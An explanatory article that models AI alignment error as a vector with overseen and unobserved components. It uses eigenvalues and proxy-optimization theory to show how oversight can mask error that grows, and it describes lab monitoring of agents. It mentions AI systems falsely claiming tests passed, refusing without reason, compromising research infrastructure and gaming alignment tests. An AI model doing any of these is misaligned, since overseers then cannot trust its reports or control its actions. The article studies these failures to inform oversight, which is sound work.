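# Alignment error that shrinks where overseers measure it and grows where they do not

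## What is alignment error, and why describe it with many numbers?

Alignment, in artificial intelligence, means getting an AI system to act as its developers intend. Large language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, never match that intention exactly. They learn their behaviour from enormous amounts of text and from scored practice, rather than having it written rule by rule, and they learn some things nobody wanted. Alignment error is the gap between how an AI system is disposed to act and what its developers intend. The gap includes what the system would do in situations it has not yet encountered, so a large error can exist for a long time before anyone runs into it. The standard is the developers' intention, whether good or bad, so a system that faithfully serves malicious developers has no alignment error, though it is dangerous for other reasons.

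The subject has become more pressing because AI systems now help to build their successors. Anthropic told investors in the filing for its stock-market listing that it uses each version of Claude to help build the next, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. Each step from an AI system to the successor it helps to build is a generation. An error in one system can carry over into the next, and it is unclear what happens over many generations. *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark on Anthropic's use of its own models, considers two opposite outcomes. Well-aligned models might solve alignment problems that people have not, or the rare misalignment in today's models might compound over generations until people lose control.

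### How one generation shapes the next

Developers build a language model in roughly two stages. They first train it to predict text. Then they shape its behavior, partly with examples of good answers and partly with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the model toward whatever scored well. Engineers also write the software, researchers choose and run experiments, and testers probe the finished model. An older model can help with all of this work, and wherever it does, its errors can affect the new model.

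Training data is the most direct route. If the older model writes the example answers, or picks which ones to keep, the new model learns to imitate its habits, including habits nobody noticed. Grading has a subtler effect. If the older model scores the new one's attempts and slightly prefers a confident tone, confident answers will score a little higher than honestly uncertain ones. Over many thousands of attempts, training then pushes the new model toward confidence, although no person chose that. Some of the code the older model writes may determine what counts as success, and a faulty script that marks unfinished tasks as solved will reward the new model for leaving tasks unfinished. An older model that runs the evaluations will tend to miss faults it cannot recognise, which may well be the faults it shares. An older model that advises researchers on which results to believe, or which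 safety problem to work on next, indirectly affects all the other routes.

Most of these routes are already in use. Business Standard reported from the same filing that Claude increasingly runs experiments, generates and processes training data, automates evaluations and safety audits, and writes and reviews code. Claude has also done alignment research. In an experiment that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude-based agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They tried to close the gap between what the weak supervisor achieves alone and what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 cumulative hours, for about $18,000 of computing. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models. People had also chosen the problem and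 written the scoring rubric, and there is no rubric for much of what a company would like to know about alignment.

### How much of the work AI now does

Code is the easiest part to count. In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025, and for September the company reported more than 90%. The two figures may not measure the same thing, since the earlier one is a share of lines merged to production. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing with the September figure does not define a "contribution". Anthropic also concedes that outsiders have not verified several of its operating metrics.

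Who wrote the code is a poor guide to who steers the work. To measure the latter, Anthropic has built an index using a scale from the research institute Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL4, the "leads" level, AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. It collaborated closely or led in more than 90% of the work and reached AL5 in none. Anthropic based these figures on a sample of about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July, according to a Chinese-language report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Claude studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels,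 so the estimate of Claude's share depends partly on Claude's own judgement. This case is easier than many because people could check a sample of the ratings by hand.

An agent is a model that uses tools to work through a task over many steps. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every human workday in its research organisation as of mid-August. Before June, the agents' total was below the humans'. Running time doesn't measure achievement, and over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. OpenAI also sorted its agents' work by Epoch AI's six phases of AI research: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Agent use grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction. People still set the research priorities and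 choose whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the nearest thing to an outside check. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, studied Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff between August and October. It found that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as quoted in The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration but calls that number very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Most of the help came from AI as an assistant. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating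 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that METR concluded AI "can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own".

Readers have to take much of this on trust, since Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also warns that the index may overstate the real gain because it covers tasks that are easy to verify. This matters for alignment too, because AI progress is easiest to see where someone can check the answer, and the errors that are hardest to catch occur where checking is difficult.

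### Error as a list of numbers

Suppose a company has an AI system that writes code, reports on experiments and advises researchers. The system departs from the company's intentions in three ways. It sometimes claims that a program passed its tests when the tests failed or never ran. It sometimes refuses requests without good reason. And on research questions that nobody can check, it is a little too optimistic about methods that resemble the ones its developers used to build it.

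Each fault has a rate, counted per hundred relevant cases. For false test claims, the company reruns the tests and compares the results. For refusals, reviewers read a sample and mark the unjustified ones, though they disagree about some borderline cases. For the slant, the rate would be how often the system's advice leans away from what a fair and fully informed researcher would say. Nobody can measure this, because nobody has that researcher's answers. Many of these questions, though perhaps not all, have a fair answer, but people learn it too late, when the favoured method fails five years on.

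Suppose the numbers are 8, 6 and 1. Alignment error is then the vector (8, 6, 1), an ordered list of numbers with one component for each kind of departure. The three numbers also fix a point in a space with three axes, where perfect alignment is the point (0, 0, 0). The word "direction" comes from this geometry, in which the error can grow along one axis while it shrinks along another.

In each generation, the company measures false test claims and refusals and trains the successor to do less of both. These are overseen directions, components that people measure and correct every generation. The slant is an unobserved direction because no test measures it. A component that people measure but never correct also counts as unobserved, because it continues in the same way.

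The multiplier of a direction is the factor by which error along it changes over one generation. The error shrinks if the multiplier is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that the multiplier is 0.5 for false test claims and for refusals, and 1.5 for the slant. The figure for the slant assumes that a system that overrates its own kind of method will help build a successor with more of the same bias.

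| Component (cases per hundred) | Kind of direction | Multiplier | Starting system | After one generation | After two generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about test results | Overseen | 0.5 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Unjustified refusals | Overseen | 0.5 | 6 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Slanted judgement on uncheckable questions | Unobserved | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |

Someone with only the company's test results would see the sum of the two measured numbers fall from 14 to 3.5. The total including the slant also falls, from 15 to 5.75, even though the slant more than doubles. We can use algebra to work out how long such a total can keep falling.

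A single total would be simpler to work with, but it omits information needed for prediction. A second system that starts at (1, 6, 8), with the same oversight and multipliers, also has a total of 15. After two generations it is at (0.25, 1.5, 18), a total of 19.75, compared with 5.75 for the first system. A total also requires weights for different kinds of error, such as whether one slanted judgement is as bad as one false test claim or fifty times worse. Keeping a list at least postpones that choice.

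Coverage means which directions of alignment error oversight measures and corrects, and how often. In the example, it is two directions out of three, every generation. Average fidelity means how well alignment survives a generation, averaged over all directions or over all tests. The three multipliers average about 0.83, which looks like steady improvement, and the two for directions with tests average 0.5, which looks better still. If the company pushed the multiplier for refusals down to 0.1, the average over all three would fall to 0.7, but the slant would grow as fast as before.

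The average also depends on how we list the components. If we split refusals into ten components, one per topic (medicine, chemistry and so on), each with a multiplier of 0.5, the list grows to twelve components and the average drops from 0.83 to 0.58, even though the system has not changed.

### Where oversight stops

Companies do publish figures that look like measures of coverage. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* aims to track three things, one of which is how well people can oversee and interrupt AI agents. Mint reported that about 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor screens every action before execution, and it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system reviews the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly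 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 of those reach a person.

That covers every action, but not necessarily every direction of alignment error. An agent that recommends the wrong experiment for slightly slanted reasons has done nothing dangerous for a monitor to block. Blocking an action also doesn't change the disposition behind it, and changing that disposition requires changing the training.

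A direction may go unobserved because no test for it exists, as with the slant, or because the test doesn't work. The second possibility can be hard to rule out, as a test of research judgement at Anthropic illustrates. Staff found 129 moments in real work sessions where a researcher had gone off on a detour, showed various Claude models only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model or the person had chosen better. It preferred the best model's choice 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. To check the judge for bias, the team repeated the test on 127 moments where the person's next move had been strong. In those cases, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

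This is decent evidence that the judge does not favour models in general. It is much weaker evidence against a bias that the judge and contestant share, such as a preference for certain kinds of experiment. Here, knowing how the session ended helps the judge correct for a shared bias, but it would not have that check on a question with no outcome yet.

A test can also catch some errors and miss others. Anthropic estimated that an automated Claude review of every code change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. Those were bugs rather than alignment errors, and catching a third would have been a real gain because engineers had missed them all, but about two thirds would still have gone through.

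The last way a direction can go unobserved is that the test works and the result is bad, but the company carries on because a fix would take time or make something else worse. Companies do sometimes accept the delay. After OpenAI discovered in July 2026 that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while it tightened controls. OpenAI reported that when it then restricted its new Astra model further in August, computing for Astra-class training fell by 59.2% in a week, but increases for other models offset about 85% of the decline. Training therefore continued at nearly the same volume, but more of it was on other models, which a finding about Astra does not correct.

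Describing alignment error with separate numbers is an idealization. People choose the categories, such as refusals and slant, rather than finding them in the model, and two teams might choose differently. Correcting one fault may worsen or improve another, but the table treats them as independent. Real multipliers will vary between generations as methods change, and new faults may appear that had no entry before. Nobody has measured every component for any system. Companies measure some with tests of uneven quality, and the components that overseers don't observe are mostly missing from the record. Favaro and Clark acknowledge that it may be impossible to build and verify the tools that would show whether error is shrinking or compounding.

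## How can total error fall for several generations and then grow?

In the earlier three-part example, total error dropped from 15 to 5.75 over two generations. If the same rates continue, it falls to about 5.1 in the third generation, rises to 5.9 in the fourth, and passes 15 in the seventh, when the slant accounts for nearly all of it. Oversight does not get worse over this period, and the slant grows by the same factor of 1.5 each generation. The total falls at first only because the two measured faults start out so much larger than the slant.

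Some linear algebra shows when this happens with any number of directions, and when it doesn't.

### One equation for all the directions

Write e(t) for the alignment error of generation t, as a list of numbers. A simple model of how one generation's error becomes the next one's is

e(t+1) = M e(t) + w(t)

M is a matrix, a grid of numbers with one row and one column for each direction. Each entry is the amount that one unit of error in its column's direction adds to the next generation's error in its row's direction. The entries on the diagonal, where row and column stand for the same direction, are the multipliers. The other entries are couplings, the effects of one direction on another. The last term, w(t), is noise, which is fresh error that enters with each generation regardless of the previous one, perhaps from a bad batch of examples. Suppose for now that it averages zero and has a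 typical size (standard deviation) of s.

Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2025) used this kind of equation for a related problem in *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* They studied several models that train, generation after generation, on a mixture of real data and the models' own output. Their theory covers linear regression, which is far simpler than the learning a language model does. In it, each generation's estimates are a matrix times the previous generation's, plus a contribution from the real data and noise. They then ran three small language models through 15 generations and found behaviour that resembled the predictions. The study measures errors of accuracy, so it supports the form of the equation but not any particular multiplier for alignment.

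In the simplest case, the overseen error x and the unobserved error u do not affect each other. Each generation multiplies x by a and u by g. If a is 0.5, less than a thousandth of the original x remains after ten generations. Fresh error of typical size s also arrives each generation, which keeps x at a typical size of s/√(1 − a²), or about 1.15s. Whether the total grows in the long run therefore depends on g.

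If g is below 1, the unobserved error stays bounded too, by the same formula. Its typical size settles at about 2.3s when g is 0.9 and 7.1s when g is 0.99. The error can still be large, especially if the fresh error goes in the same direction every generation instead of averaging out. A steady push of b per generation leaves a lasting error of b/(1 − g), which is 10b when g is 0.9 and 100b when g is 0.99. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes a similar gap in a model of an AI system that follows social norms while the norms move at a constant speed. The system never catches up, and the size of the gap depends on the speed of the norms and the system's learning rate, but not on how strong the alignment is.

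*Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) analyses a case where the error in each direction has its own multiplier. Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step, and in this case each generation trains partly on the previous one's images. Errors in fine statistical detail shrink faster from one generation to the next than errors in coarse structure, but both shrink because some fresh real data enters each time. The models still end up permanently away from the real data, because each generation stops removing noise slightly early, for numerical reasons. This leaves a little blur, which acts as a steady push on the error. A multiplier below 1 therefore guarantees that the error settles, but how far from zero it settles depends on the size of the push.

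At exactly 1, old error neither fades nor grows, and each generation adds a random step to it, which makes the error a random walk. The steps partly cancel, so the error's typical size grows with the square root of the number of generations, reaching 10s after 100 generations and 20s after 400. Vu and colleagues found the same growth when their models train on generated data alone. The variance (the square of the typical size) rises in proportion to the number of generations. If the models keep any fixed share of real data, the variance levels off, given a condition on how the datasets relate to each other. Real data helps there for roughly the same reason oversight helps here. It comes from outside the chain and pulls every generation back toward the same place.

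When g is above 1, the unobserved error u compounds. At g = 1.2, it doubles about every four generations. Zero error is then a saddle point, meaning that the observed error x shrinks toward zero while u grows away from it.

### Ten directions, nine of them measured

Suppose a system has ten directions of alignment error. Overseers measure and correct nine of them, each of which starts at 1 and has a multiplier of 0.5. The tenth is unobserved, starts at 0.05 and has a multiplier of 1.2. These numbers are invented and favor the overseers, because the only direction they miss starts at a twentieth the size of each of the others. The average multiplier is (9 × 0.5 + 1.2)/10, or 0.57.

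The total error is the square root of the sum of the squared errors in all ten dimensions. This is the Euclidean distance between the system and perfect alignment.

| Generation | Each of the nine overseen errors | Unobserved error | Total error (length) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.125 | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
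| 15 | 0.00003 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| 23 | 0.0000001 | 3.31 | 3.31 |

The total error falls by about 95% in five generations. By then the unobserved error is already larger than the other nine combined, and the total rises from the sixth generation on. It passes its starting value at generation 23, which would take a little under six years at four generations a year.

A dashboard of measured scores would show error halving every generation, with 97% of it gone by generation 5. Between generations 5 and 10, the dashboard would show a further 32-fold improvement while the true total doubled. In practice, noise would make the measured scores level off at a low value, which would look like a solved problem.

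Better correction of the nine overseen directions does not postpone the crossing. If their multiplier were 0.1, total error would drop to 0.08 by generation 2 but still pass 3 at generation 23. Halving the initial unobserved error delays the crossing by fewer than four generations. Lowering that error's multiplier to 1.1 delays the crossing by about twenty generations, and lowering it below 1 prevents it.

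More complex models can produce the same split between what people measure and what they care about. *Human-AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse* (2026) describes people and AI systems that keep learning from each other's output. The system's output comes to resemble human writing while drifting away from the world it is supposed to describe. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) treats alignment testing as a selection pressure on a population of models, and most of the strategies it simulates end with models that score well but have low true value. Both papers are theoretical, so they show that the pattern arises easily in models but not how common it is in practice.

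EleutherAI's *dynamical models of ai governability* simulates how the share of AI labour that makes future systems harder to oversee changes over time. In the simulation, observed misbehaviour usually rises with actual misbehaviour, though more weakly, so it gives some warning. But nearly identical observations can come from a path that ends well and one that ends badly.

### When correcting one error moves another

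So far no direction has affected any other. Coupling changes the equations, leaving out the noise, to

x(t+1) = a x(t) + p u(t)

u(t+1) = q x(t) + g u(t)

where p is the effect of unobserved error on overseen error and q is the effect in the other direction. Both are harmful when positive.

Suppose first that p is zero and that correction leaks, meaning that each time training removes a unit of overseen error, a fraction k of that unit reappears in the unobserved direction (the next section discusses why). The corrections get smaller each generation, so the leaks do too. With a multiplier of 0.5 and a starting error of 1, the corrections are 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and so on, and their sum approaches 1 without exceeding it. The total leak therefore approaches k times the starting error. If k is 0.1 and g is exactly 1, the unobserved error grows by no more than 0.1 in total.

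The leak doesn't change either multiplier, so it can't turn a shrinking direction into a growing one. It acts like a larger starting error, whose effect fades over generations if g is below 1 and grows if g is above 1. In the ten-direction example, a 1% leak from each of the nine corrected directions moves the crossing from generation 23 to generation 18.

A strong leak can also make the total error rise for several generations before it shrinks. If a is 0.5, g is 0.9 and q is 1, and the overseen error starts at 1 with no unobserved error, the total climbs to about 1.5 by the third generation, although both errors eventually die out. *Associating the Invariant Subspaces of a Non-Normal Matrix with Transient Effects* (2019) studies such temporary growth in general, where a matrix's long-run behavior may not predict its first several steps. A few generations of rising or falling total error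 therefore don't establish whether the error will eventually grow or die out.

Optimization pressure does more damage if it does not fade as the measured error is corrected. Developers may keep optimizing for a score after the fault behind it has nearly gone. Suppose this adds a constant 0.05 to the unobserved error each generation. If the multiplier g is 0.9, the error settles at 0.5. If g is exactly 1, the error grows without limit, by 1 every twenty generations. If g is above 1, the additions compound along with the existing error.

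The pressure might also increase g by making each system more likely to pass on its unobserved faults. Even a small increase could have a large effect. Over fifty generations, an unobserved error of 0.05 would shrink to about 0.004 if g were 0.95, but grow to about 0.57 if g were 1.05.

Both couplings can also be positive. A system that is too optimistic about a favoured method may claim that the method passed tests it failed, so unobserved error adds to overseen error. Training against these false claims may then shift the optimism into advice that nobody can check, so overseen error adds to unobserved error. Error can therefore persist in both directions even if it would shrink in each one alone.

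To find out when, follow one unit of overseen error. It shrinks by a factor of a each generation, so over its whole life it adds up to 1 + a + a² + …, which is 1/(1 − a). Along the way it creates q/(1 − a) of unobserved error. Each unit of that lives for a total of 1/(1 − g) and creates p/(1 − g) of new overseen error. One trip round the loop multiplies the error by pq/((1 − a)(1 − g)). If that is less than 1, the error dies out, which gives the condition

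(1 − a)(1 − g) > pq

The error in each direction must also shrink on its own, with a and g below 1. If either shrinks slowly, the left side is small and even weak couplings can break the condition.

If a = 0.5 and g = 0.9, the left side is 0.05. With p = 0.1 and q = 0.4, the product of the couplings is 0.04, so all the error eventually shrinks, though only by about 2% a generation. With p = 0.3 and q = 0.4, the product is 0.12, so the error eventually grows. Starting from an overseen error of 1 and no unobserved error, the overseen error falls to 0.35 by the third generation, then rises, passing 1 again in the fifteenth, when the unobserved error is about twice as large.

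Here, unlike in the ten-direction example, the measured score eventually rises, which gives the company a warning. The company could easily misread the rise as a lapse in correction and correct harder, but that would not work in this case. Even if correction removed all existing overseen error each generation (a = 0), the left side would reach only 0.1, still below 0.12. If the spillover is proportional to the correction, so that q = k(1 − a), the factor (1 − a) cancels from both sides and the condition becomes 1 − g > pk. Whether the error grows then doesn't depend on how hard the company corrects the overseen direction. To stop the growth, the company has to lower g or weaken one of the couplings.

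### Why the largest eigenvalue decides

In the coupled example that grows, a mixture of an overseen error of 1 and an unobserved error of 2 keeps its proportions from one generation to the next. The equations give 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.1 and 0.4 × 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.2, so both errors grow by a factor of 1.1. A mixture that a matrix only stretches or shrinks is an eigenvector, and the factor is its eigenvalue. The matrix's second eigenvector is an overseen error of 3 with an unobserved error of −2 (a slant the other way, toward pessimism), and its eigenvalue is 0.3.

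Any starting error is some amount of the first mixture plus some amount of the second. After t generations, the first part has been multiplied by 1.1ᵗ and the second by 0.3ᵗ. After ten generations, the first is about 2.6 times its original size and the second is close to zero, so the total error grows by a factor of about 1.1 per generation unless the first part was exactly zero. The same reasoning applies to any number of directions, with rare exceptions that don't change the conclusion. Without coupling, the eigenvalues are the multipliers themselves, which is why the multiplier of 1.2 determined the long-run growth of the ten-direction system.

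The spectral radius is the size of a matrix's largest eigenvalue. When each error feeds into the next, a spectral radius below 1 means that every initial error vanishes, and one above 1 means that the error diverges from almost every starting point. *A Constitutive Markov Physics-Informed Neural Operator (MPNO) for Autoregressive Stability* (2026) states this rule for neural networks that predict a physical process one time step at a time, using each prediction as the input to the next. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) applies a version of it to mistakes that spread through the text a language model is writing.

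The average multiplier lacks this property because coupling does not change it. In the two-direction example, the average of a and g is 0.7 both when the couplings are zero and all error dies out, and when the couplings are 0.3 and 0.4 and error grows by 10% a generation. In the coupled case the eigenvalues are 1.1 and 0.3, which also average 0.7, because the eigenvalues of any matrix have the same average as its diagonal. Coupling spreads the eigenvalues apart without moving their average, so nobody can detect coupling from average fidelity.

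Without coupling, the average fails for a simpler reason. It weights every direction equally, but whether the total grows or shrinks depends on where the error currently is. In the ten-direction example, the average is 0.57 both at the start and at generation 10. The total halves at the start, when nearly all the error is in the nine overseen directions, but grows by 20% at generation 10, when nearly all of it is in the unobserved direction.

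Epidemiologists met the same problem when predicting outbreaks in mixed populations. *The Interaction between Seasonality and Pulsed Interventions against Malaria* explains that averaging the number of new infections over different types of host is generally wrong when the hosts most likely to catch the disease also pass on more or less of it than others. The average can be below 1 even when a large outbreak is possible. *Why the Spectral Radius?*, an introduction to the method epidemiologists use instead, includes the extreme case of two groups that infect only each other, so both multipliers on the diagonal are zero and so is their average. But if each case in the first group causes 8 in the second, and each case in the second causes half a case in the first, infections grow by a factor of √(8 × 0.5), or 2, per step.

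A system stays near a saddle only if it starts with exactly none of the growing mixture. In the ten-direction example, the unobserved error must be exactly zero, because even a billionth would eventually grow large. Noise would also push away a system that started at zero. If each generation adds unobserved error with a typical size of 0.01, a system that began with none has a typical error of 3 by about generation 29.

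A system can approach a saddle for a long time before leaving it. *Discrete Dynamical Systems*, a textbook section on these equations, models a pond of frogs and midges with eigenvalues 1.2 and 0.8. It starts with 700 frogs and 900,000 midges. The frogs fall to 580 after one year, 488 after two and, by the formula, about 315 in the seventh. Then they recover, and in the long run they grow by 20% a year. Most of the starting population lay along the eigenvector for 0.8, which hid the growth, so seven years of frog counts alone would have suggested extinction.

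### Where the linear model stops being reliable

Error cannot keep growing by 20% a generation indefinitely. In the ten-direction example, the unobserved error would reach 455 by generation 50, and few real faults can grow that large. For example, a system that already slants every answer cannot slant more of them. If the pond starts instead with 800 frogs and 500,000 midges, the equations give negative numbers of both, while in a real pond the midges would run out and the frogs would starve. The linear model describes the system well near zero error and becomes steadily less accurate further away.

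Other models have a built-in limit on error. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats alignment as a proportion between 0 and 1, which drift reduces and human verification restores. If verification is four times as strong as drift, alignment settles at 0.8. Without verification, it decays exponentially toward zero. The loss is fastest at the beginning, when there is most alignment to lose, so a company that stopped checking would suffer most of the harm early. An unobserved error near a saddle instead grows slowest at the beginning, so the early generations look the safest.

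In EleutherAI's simulation, growth levels off well short of complete takeover. Under its central assumptions, the uncooperative share of AI labour settles at about 25%, well above the 10% that the post treats as high risk, so a system can be stable and still unacceptable. Growth can also level off early enough to be unimportant. If the unobserved error in the ten-direction example levelled off at 0.5, the total would never return to 3, and the company would have ended up much better off.

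The level at which growth stops also matters for directions that do little harm. Euclidean length counts every direction equally, but suppose the growing direction is a fondness for long sentences, and a unit of it is a thousandth as bad as a unit of dishonesty. Weighting it accordingly moves the crossing from generation 23 to generation 61. In a linear model, weighting can only delay the crossing, because the direction keeps growing. A fondness for long sentences is harmless because sentences can get only so long. An eigenvalue above 1 is therefore a reason to find out what is growing and where it would stop, and some growing directions will turn out not to matter.

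Constant multipliers are another simplification. If multipliers change between generations, error can shrink even when their average is above 1. For example, if the multiplier for a single direction alternates between 1.5 and 0.6, the average is 1.05, but the error falls by 10% every two generations because 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9.

With coupling, alternating between training recipes can make error grow even when either recipe, used every time, would eventually remove it. Suppose a company alternates between two recipes, and under each of them both directions have a multiplier of 0.8. Under one recipe, error in the overseen direction spills into the unobserved direction with a coupling of 0.4, and under the other the spill runs in reverse. Error then grows by about 2.5% a generation, because each direction's error feeds the other. *Recurrent Amplification and Exact Nonexpansiveness Criteria for Query-Driven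 Erasure* (2026) reports a similar effect in a system that updates its internal state token by token. Every step had a spectral radius of 0.995, so any one of them repeated alone would have shrunk the state, yet repeating one particular 32-step sequence made it grow, which testing each step separately would have missed.

The model also assumes that an unobserved direction stays unobserved, however large the error in it gets. By generation 23 the error in the tenth direction is 66 times its original size, and a fault that grew that much would probably cause visible problems, such as a failed project or a puzzled customer. But if the people investigating those problems rely on AI systems with the same fault, they may well attribute them to something else.

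## Why would pressure on measured qualities damage unmeasured ones?

The linear model includes a number for how much correcting one fault does harm elsewhere, but it doesn't explain why the harm occurs. The usual explanation starts from Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. A school whose funding depends on test scores will start teaching to the test, and the scores will then be a worse measure of what its pupils know. Goodhart pressure is the harm that optimizing a measure does to qualities the measure leaves out.

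In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) offer an explanation in which all the qualities depend on the same limited resources, so a system that keeps increasing the measured ones eventually has to take resources from the rest. Goodhart's law doesn't explain why the unmeasured qualities should get worse instead of staying the same.

### Four qualities and one budget

In their model, a robot (their word for any AI agent) changes the world on a person's behalf. The state of the world is a list of L numerical attributes, and the person wants more of each. A function U gives the person's utility, meaning how good the state is overall. A second function C gives the state's cost, which also rises with every attribute, and the robot can reach only states whose cost is within a fixed budget. Each attribute has a minimum value.

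The person cannot write down everything they care about, so the robot's goal is a proxy that depends on only J of the L attributes, where J < L. The model assumes only one thing about the robot's route, which is that the robot moves gradually through feasible states until the proxy is as high as it can go.

Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

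Suppose, for example, that revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, which uses the whole budget. No attribute can go below zero, and the system shifts attention evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
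| 6 | 3.7 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy rises throughout. True utility first rises from 16 to 20, because the system is trading plentiful attributes for scarce ones, and then falls below its starting value. Much of the loss comes from the last 1% of improvement in the proxy, from 14 to 14.14, which uses up all the remaining diversity and well-being and lowers utility by almost 2. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of attributes as the proxy, and each time the system eventually did more harm than good.

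Their Theorem 1 explains the last row. If the robot's path settles at some state, every attribute that the proxy leaves out is at its floor there. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed budget on an attribute in the proxy. That would raise the proxy, so the robot would not have settled there. The argument holds for any proxy that rises with each of its attributes, whatever path the robot takes.

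In AI training, the attributes would be qualities of the system, such as honesty about test results, and a shortfall in one would be alignment error in that direction. The budget is harder to identify. Some qualities exclude each other within a single answer, since a reply can't both sound certain and admit doubt. Others may compete for training time or for space in an answer, because readers will tolerate only so much length.

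### How bad the outcome can get

Whether an attribute at its floor is a disaster depends on where the floor is. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, a philosophical reassessment of the model, gives a smaller example with two attributes, happiness x and beauty y. True utility is x + y, and the budget requires that 2ˣ + 2ʸ be at most 20. The best state has about 3.32 of each, totaling 6.64. If the proxy counts only happiness, a robot that starts with 3 of each ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, so true utility falls from 6 to 4.25.

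Suppose the floor for beauty is −10 instead of zero. Happiness can never exceed 4.32, because 2 to the power 4.32 uses the whole budget, so cutting beauty below zero adds almost no happiness. The robot still cuts beauty to −10, because the proxy gives no weight to the lost beauty. The total ends at about −5.7, or about −95.7 if the floor is −100.

Theorem 2 states the general condition for this kind of unlimited loss. For any level of utility, however low, the theorem concerns the set of all states that meet the resource constraint and are at least that good, ignoring the floors. It requires this set to be compact, which here means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that either violates the constraint or is too bad. If this holds for every level of utility, optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided an omitted attribute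 has a low enough floor. If it doesn't hold, the guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

If the set of states that are within budget and have at least the chosen level of utility is compact, one of them has the highest proxy value in the set. From that state, the robot can still lower an omitted attribute, if its floor is low enough, and use the freed budget to raise the proxy. The new state is within budget but has a higher proxy value than any state in the set, so its utility must be below the chosen level. A robot that maximizes the proxy must therefore also end up below that level. Compactness holds, for example, when utility and cost are both sums of separate terms for each attribute, marginal cost never becomes negligible, and a unit of budget spent on an attribute adds less and less utility as the attribute grows.

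Even a small weight on the missing attribute changes the result greatly. In the happiness and beauty example, a proxy that counts beauty at a tenth of its true weight leads to 4.18 of happiness and 0.86 of beauty, a total of 5.05, whether the floor is 0 or −100. At a hundredth of its true weight, the total is about 2. Both totals are worse than the starting total of 6 but far better than −95.7. An honest but badly underweighted test may therefore prevent most of the damage of having no test.

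Neth argues that compactness is still the wrong condition. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee harm when the floors are where they actually are. If the robot in the example starts with 2 of each attribute and the floor for beauty is zero, the total rises from 4 to 4.25, even though compactness holds. It is also too strong because it excludes every utility function with a limit on how bad things can get. Suppose someone rescales true utility to lie between 0 and 1 but keeps the same ranking of states. The robot does the same thing, and the result is just as far down the ranking, but compactness fails.

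Neth's alternative, Actual Balance, holds if some omitted attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's state. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that fully optimizing the proxy leaves people worse off than when they started. A weaker version, Minimal Balance, requires only that the best feasible states keep some omitted attribute above its floor. Optimizing the proxy then misses the best outcome but may still improve on the present.

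Actual Balance is easier to apply to AI systems than compactness. For example, a system with no candour on questions that nobody can check would probably be worse than today's systems, even if it had perfect scores on every test. The same claim is doubtful for a pleasant writing style, since better test results might justify losing it.

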